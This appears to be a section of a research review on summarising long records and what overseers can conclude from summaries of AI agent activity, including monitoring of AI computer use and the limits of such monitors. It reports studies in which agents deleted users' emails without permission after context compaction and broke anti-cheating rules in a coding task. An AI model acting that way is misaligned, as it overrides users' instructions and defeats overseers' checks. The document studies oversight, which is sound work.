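*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TierMem, an agent memory system that answers from summaries by default and goes back to the record when necessary. It stores the full history in fixed pages of about 1,000 tokens, and each summary has a pointer to the pages it came from. For each question, it finds the most relevant summaries, and a small router model checks whether they are enough. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages and can search the rest of the record in up to three rounds. It can then save what it found as a new summary, also with pointers, so that the next question on the subject takes less computation.

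Zhu and colleagues trained the router on questions that the system had answered twice, once from the summaries and once from the record. The router learned to select the record when only the answer from the record was right. They tested TierMem on LoCoMo without letting it save new summaries.

| What the system reads | Accuracy | Tokens read per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | – |
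| Summaries, with the record when the router asks for it | 85.1% | 3,396, plus 584 for the router |
| The record every time | 87.3% | 7,398 |

The reported saving is 54% of tokens, or 46% if the tokens the router reads are included. Without the pointers, accuracy on the questions that the router sent to the record fell from 81.7% to 77.5%, because the system read the wrong pages more often.

The router sent 39% of all questions to the record, including 71.7% of those that the record could answer but the summaries couldn't. Zhu and colleagues found that their summaries lacked evidence that was in the record for 15.4% of questions. If these are the questions that only the record could answer, about seven in ten of the questions sent to the record didn't need it, and around 4% of all questions were answered from inadequate summaries.

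### Programs that search the text

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a way to process a long text without summarising it beforehand. The method stores the text in a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it. The code can print a passage, search for a word, or split the text into chunks and send each one to another model with a question. The main model receives only limited output from each step, so a long text doesn't fill its context window. The number of calls to other models can grow large, and the instructions for one of the models tested warn against making 1,000 separate calls.

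If the text of the accounts log has been kept, one line of code can check whether account X appears, without any model reading the log. Answering the same question without the text requires a summary of thousands of bits per chunk. Code is less useful for questions about meaning, such as whether any email in an archive contains a veiled threat. For those, models have to read the chunks knowing the question, and read them again for each new question.

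*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies a simpler version, in which the code can't call other models. The model can print any amount of the text, so it can search first and then read the relevant parts itself.

### Noticing that something is missing

A system that starts from a summary rereads the text only if it detects that the summary is inadequate. This can be hard, because a summary that omits a fact may read as smoothly as one whose source never contained that fact. Lee and colleagues warn that a model that needs a detail missing from its gists may make it up without indicating that it has.

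Yao and colleagues tested how well a model can detect such gaps. They shortened the MultiRC paragraphs to a quarter of their sentences, then asked gpt-6-luna to rate whether the remaining text contained what each later question needed. For the quarter of questions with the lowest ratings, they let the model answer from the full paragraph.

| Questions answered from the full text | MultiRC accuracy | FEVER accuracy |
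|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 71% |
| A random quarter | 73% | 77% |
| The quarter rated least answerable | 74% | 86% |

On MultiRC, nearly all of the improvement came from rereading more text, and choosing the questions by their ratings added less than two percentage points. Accuracy was 89% when the model had the full text for every question. The model was fairly good at detecting lost evidence. Given one question that had lost some and one that hadn't, it rated the first lower 83% of the time. But 96% of the later questions had lost at least one sentence of evidence, and the model still answered many of them correctly. It was worse at identifying the questions where the loss had led to a wrong answer, which it rated lower 71% of the time. On FEVER it did so 87% of the time, and the ratings were much more useful.

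Checking also uses tokens. When Yao and colleagues added the check and a second reading for a quarter of the questions, the break-even point rose from 6.6 later questions to 11.4 on Evidence Inference, and from 7.8 to 119 on FEVER. On MultiRC the combination never broke even, because each question then used more tokens than reading the full paragraph. These figures assume the check is made in the same request as the answer, and a separate check uses more tokens.

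A system that detects a gap still has to find the right part of the text. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues cut the records of customer-service agents to a quarter of their length and left a few keywords in place of each missing piece. For 73% of the questions, the model judged that the shortened record probably lacked the answer, and the system fetched the missing pieces whose keywords best matched the question. Accuracy reached 69.1%, compared with 88.8% for the full record, and the two readings together used 2% more tokens than reading the full record once. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to fetching the wrong pieces. ReadAgent had an easier task, since its gists covered every page and its texts were mostly connected narratives.

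### Summaries that show where to look

For some question families, a summary can reliably show when a chunk needs rereading. A Bloom filter never misses an account that is present, so a reader can skip any chunk whose filter returns no. If the filter returns yes, a program or a reader can check the chunk itself, so the final answer is always right.

With a 1% false-positive rate, an auditor searching for an absent account reads an average of 0.64 of the 64 chunks unnecessarily. Even the 100-token budget becomes useful, since the best possible filter of that size has a 31% false-positive rate and lets the auditor skip more than two thirds of the chunks. The auditor can't safely skip chunks based on a written summary, because an account that it doesn't mention may still be in the chunk.

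## What can an overseer safely conclude from reusable summaries?

People sometimes have to judge work that is too large for them to read, such as a year of an AI agent's activity. In recursive oversight, the overseer splits the job into smaller tasks and relies on answers from other people or models, who can split their own tasks the same way. An overseer can do this with little work by using a tree of reusable summaries, but has to know which conclusions the summaries can support.

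### Judging summaries of unread books

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built their tree of book summaries to test this kind of oversight. Their paid labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. A single step of the tree took less than a fiftieth of that time.

A program split each book into an average of about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens each. The language model GPT-3 summarised each chunk in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13. It then combined up to eight results at a time until one summary of at most 384 tokens covered the whole book, which usually took four levels of summarising. At each step, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level to help it follow the story. The model had no question to answer, so all the summaries were query-oblivious.

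Labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its own summaries. Wu and colleagues used the comparisons to train a second model to predict people's preferences, then trained the summariser to score well on those predictions. Labellers judged each summary only against the model's direct input, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so they didn't need to read the book. But if a chunk summary left out the murder weapon, a labeller one level up couldn't notice, and the next summary could get full marks without it. The researchers would have liked labellers to consult the original text when necessary, but they chose the simpler arrangement, partly because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

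Labellers who had read the whole books rated more than 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and more than 15% of them 5 out of 7. On average, the summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Ratings were lower for whole books than for any single step, because errors from every level added up. Today's models would write better summaries, but a labeller who sees only the direct input would still miss anything a lower level had left out.

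### Tracing a fact to its source

Wu and colleagues point out that an overseer who has the whole tree can trace a "relatively isolated fact" in the top summary back to the original text. At the largest sizes they describe, tracing one fact to its chunk requires reading fewer than 7,000 tokens. The tree doesn't reduce the reading needed to check what the summary leaves out. To confirm that the book contains nothing about some event, the overseer would have to read all 200 chunks, or about 120,000 tokens.

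Tracing is useful because summaries can contain errors and details that aren't in the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. When the researchers gave the model a version of Harry Potter with many of the characters renamed, it still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, a name it must have learned in training.

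Omissions are harder to deal with. A detail in a mystery may become important only at the end of the book, after the model has summarised the chunk that contains it. Resentment between two characters may be a main theme of the book but build up through many remarks that are each too minor to include in a summary. Labellers also reported more obvious failures, such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

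### Questions the summaries were not written for

Wu and colleagues tested the summaries on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, by having a separate model answer from the summaries alone. Its answers scored 21.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers when it read the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it read only the top one. An earlier system that searched the full text had scored 32.0. OpenAI amended its original claim about NarrativeQA after learning of better earlier results, according to a footnote in its announcement of the research, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

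This was a fairly easy test for a general summary. The questions came from Wikipedia's summaries of the same works, so they tend to concern events that someone had already chosen to summarize. An overseer may ask about much smaller details.

The researchers also ran the whole tree again for individual questions. At every step, they told the model to answer the question or, if it found no answer, to summarise anything relevant. By their own judgement, 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from these query-aware summaries, compared with 10 of 100 from the general ones. The sample was small, and a substantial share of the questions seemed to be paired with the wrong book, which limits how well any method could do. The query-aware method also needed more than 220 summarising steps per question, whereas the general summaries could be reused for all 30 or so questions about a book.

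As in the FEVER tests, right answers didn't always depend on the text supplied. GPT-3 did extremely well on the same questions without any summary, apparently because it had memorized the books.

### Sending the question to every paragraph

In a 2018 talk, Ought described a form of recursive oversight in which the question comes before the reading. Each person gets one question and a short time, such as 15 minutes. They can answer it, make notes, or pass sub-questions to other people, who see only what the sub-question contains. A book is too long to include in a question, so people pass a pointer, a short reference that the recipient can open if needed. One person might ask why the protagonist crashed the car and attach a pointer to the whole book. The recipient can then ask other people narrower questions, with pointers to single chapters.

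Each reader has the question and access to the text, so nobody has to decide in advance what the book's summary should keep. Answers can also contain pointers, so the overseer can open the passage behind a claim. Ought also planned to save answers and reuse them, but only when the same question came up again in the same context.

Ought later tested question-directed reading on reports of medical trials. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, began with a system that ranked a report's paragraphs by relevance and answered from the top one. It correctly judged whether a trial had used a placebo in 71% of 48 cases. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo because the ranking had failed to pick the paragraph that described the placebo most clearly.

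The improved system checked whether each paragraph indicated that there was a placebo, then combined the answers. It was right in 47 of 48 cases (98%). A program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, so most of the gain probably came from covering the whole report. The keyword program was much worse at describing the placebo, with 10% accuracy on 20 trials. The language model reached 65% on that task when it answered from several relevant paragraphs together.

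### Which questions can the overseer rely on?

Suppose a company keeps records of 64,000 sessions between customers and an AI agent, in 64 chunks of 1,000 sessions. The lower bounds and sampling results from earlier sections lead to very different advice depending on the question.

| What the overseer wants | Example | What small summaries can support |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a fixed checklist | Did the agent refund more than $500 in any session? | A yes or a no, as reliable as the readers |
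| A rate or a trend | What share of sessions ended in a complaint? | A close estimate |
| One rare event or exact detail | Did the agent promise customer Y a replacement? | A yes if the writer kept it, but no dependable no |
| A follow-up to an earlier answer | Complaints rose in March. What had changed? | Only what the writer happened to keep |

For a checklist of 20 yes-or-no questions, a chunk summary needs only 20 bits, and so does every summary higher in the tree. If readers also cite one session number for each yes, a chunk summary takes 200 bits, or about 12 tokens. The 64 readers give 1,280 answers, so if they make mistakes 1% of the time, about 13 answers will be wrong. The overseer can catch a false yes by opening the cited session, but a false no has no cited session to check. Adding a twenty-first question later means reading all 64 chunks again.

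To estimate a rate, the overseer needs a random sample of the sessions themselves. A summary's statement that "most customers were satisfied" may be true, but it has no margin of error. With 1,060 random sessions from each month, the overseer can estimate each month's complaint rate to within 5 percentage points, with 99% probability. The estimated difference between two months could then be off by up to 10 points, so an apparent rise of 15 points is very probably real, while a rise of 3 points may be sampling error.

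No small general summary can preserve every detail like the promise to customer Y or account X in the log. An overseer who knows beforehand that promises of replacements matter can have the readers list them all, which is manageable if there are few. Details that nobody has a reason to list until a dispute begins are harder to preserve.

An overseer can't know all their follow-up questions in advance, because those questions depend on answers they don't have yet. If complaints rose in March, the cause might be a new refund policy, a fault in one product or a change in how the agent phrased its apologies. A summary might happen to include the detail that identifies the cause. An overseer who expects to investigate further needs the original records, or pointers to them, and will have to reread parts of them.

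### Omission and absence

When an overseer looks for an event in a summary and finds nothing, either the event didn't happen or the summary left it out. How much the overseer should learn from this depends on r, the probability that the summary would have included the event if it had happened. Assuming that the summary never reports an event that didn't occur, Bayes' rule gives

odds that it happened, after finding nothing = odds before × (1 − r)

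The next table starts from a 10% chance that the event happened.

| Chance that the summary would include the event | Chance that it happened, after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 17% | 8.4% |
| 66% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0.2% |

If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summarising step, it has only a 66% chance of surviving all four levels of a typical tree in Wu and colleagues' system. An overseer who knows only that the chunk summaries are good could easily trust the top one too much. Most overseers don't know r, the chance of surviving each step, for the event they care about, and a figure for average events may be far too high for an unusual one. They can estimate it by adding known events to copies of the records and counting how many reach the top summary.

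An explicit "not mentioned" can be as uninformative as a gap. Reppert and colleagues also asked how well participants in each group of a trial had kept to the treatment. The reports had this information for 56 of 135 groups. The original system, which read one paragraph, wrongly replied "not mentioned" for 51 of those 56. Its overall accuracy implies that such a reply was right about 58% of the time. The information was missing from the reports for 59% of all the groups, so the reply gave a user practically no evidence either way.

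That system was given the question but read too little of the text. A negative answer is much more reliable if a reader has checked every chunk for the specific event.

### Instructions that disappear

Omissions can do direct harm when an AI agent works from a summary of its own history. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "side constraints", which are instructions about how to carry out a task and apply until the user changes them. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act until instructed. After the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, a model replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue.

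Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent made unauthorised deletions in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so preserving an instruction doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it.

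Wang and colleagues then added constraints to long chats, records of tool use and research sessions. The summarising methods they tested kept 17% of these constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst. LLMLingua-2, which did well on later MultiRC questions, kept almost none. Of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

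Summaries of longer records lost a larger share of the constraints. On one dataset, summaries kept up to about 90% of constraints when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and that share fell as the text grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each part of a longer text had less space. Constraints near the end of the record were usually kept more often than those at the beginning, where users tend to put their ground rules.

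*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports a much better result from real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions, or 75.5% as judged by a second model. But many of these instructions described the product the user wanted, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

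The 17% and 81% figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Wang and colleagues usually added a constraint once, at the start of a conversation that was mostly about other topics. In the coding sessions, instructions were part of the work, and the summaries came from different software and models. Judging by the coding sessions, about 64% of rules about how an agent should behave survive one summary, so an overseer can't assume that a rule missing from a summary never existed.

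Repeated summarising removes more of them. In another test from the same paper, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary, nearly two from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. These omissions can't explain why some agents broke the rules, because those agents had started breaking them before the first summary.

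Wang and colleagues got much better results by handling constraints separately from the summary. A small model checks each user message for standing constraints and adds any it finds to a list kept beside the summary. This kept 90–95% of the constraints. Telling the main summariser to look out for constraints also helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% of them on the long chats. As in the placebo experiment, the successful method asked one narrow question about every small piece of the text.

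### Should the writer know what the overseer suspects?

There are reasonable arguments on both sides. They are based on the order of events, and the experiments provide only indirect evidence about them.

If an overseer suspects that an agent misled customers and asks 64 readers to report anything misleading, some readers may report a remark that is only ambiguous. A summary finished before the suspicion arose can't be slanted towards it. It also gives people who disagree about the agent a common record that none of them influenced by their wording of the question.

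That protection is limited. A summary written in advance can still have a general slant. Wu and colleagues' labellers found that the model overemphasised the early parts of books, and coding agents' summaries are slanted towards what the agent needs to continue its task. An overseer can also read a neutral summary selectively, or keep asking questions until one produces the expected answer.

A reader who knows what the overseer suspects can look harder for relevant evidence. Asking about something specific produced large gains in the NarrativeQA, placebo and constraint experiments. In the placebo experiment, asking a leading question about every paragraph led to at most one false report of a placebo in 48 trials. That result may not hold for "Was this misleading?", which leaves much more room for interpretation than "Was there a placebo?"

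For rare events, missing evidence seems more dangerous than slant. A reader who reports a misleading remark can attach a pointer, so the overseer can judge the remark by opening one session, whereas an omission leaves nothing to inspect. For broad judgements, such as whether the agent was generally courteous, slant is harder to detect, and a summary written before the question is known is more useful. An overseer can also measure slant by asking readers the same question about sessions that earlier checks found harmless.

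### Summaries in monitoring

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the pattern across them.

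The second level is needed because some harm is visible only when many actions are viewed together. Clicking a button on a website is harmless in a software test, but thousands of clicks may be part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. The report can show such a pattern only if the lower summaries describe the clicks, even when each one looks ordinary.

The method gives the summariser a list of particular harms, with the severity of each, and an instruction to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The summariser therefore has a rough description of the overseers' concerns, and the system can catch some harms that nobody named in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover. The method is much less suited to questions unrelated to harm.

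Anthropic's reviewers compared a varied set of summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% accurate enough to judge whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. These are good results, particularly for a model from 2024. But if 2% of summaries lack something important, a report based on 300 interactions will draw on about six incomplete summaries. Reviewers also judged completeness by what seemed important at the time, which may not include details a later investigation needs.

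Each report cites representative interactions. If a reviewer agrees that a report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random selection of the user's others. This is a good check on positive findings, since the random selection can show whether the cited examples were typical. The check doesn't measure how much misuse there was among users the system never flagged.

People can also overlook errors that are in front of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), participants who saw a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between missed small errors that had a large effect. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could also encourage them to rely too much on the agent. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes a more targeted approach, trying to identify consequential decisions by software agents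 that a user should verify. Its test cases involve omitted requirements and substitutions that change a program's meaning.

An overseer could get some idea of what the summaries miss by checking unflagged records at random. If a reviewer reads 300 random unflagged sessions and finds no misuse, the overseer can be 95% confident that misuse occurs in fewer than 1% of such sessions. Among 64,000 sessions, there could still be more than 600 with misuse. Sumers and colleagues note that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services, so even this check may have to be small.
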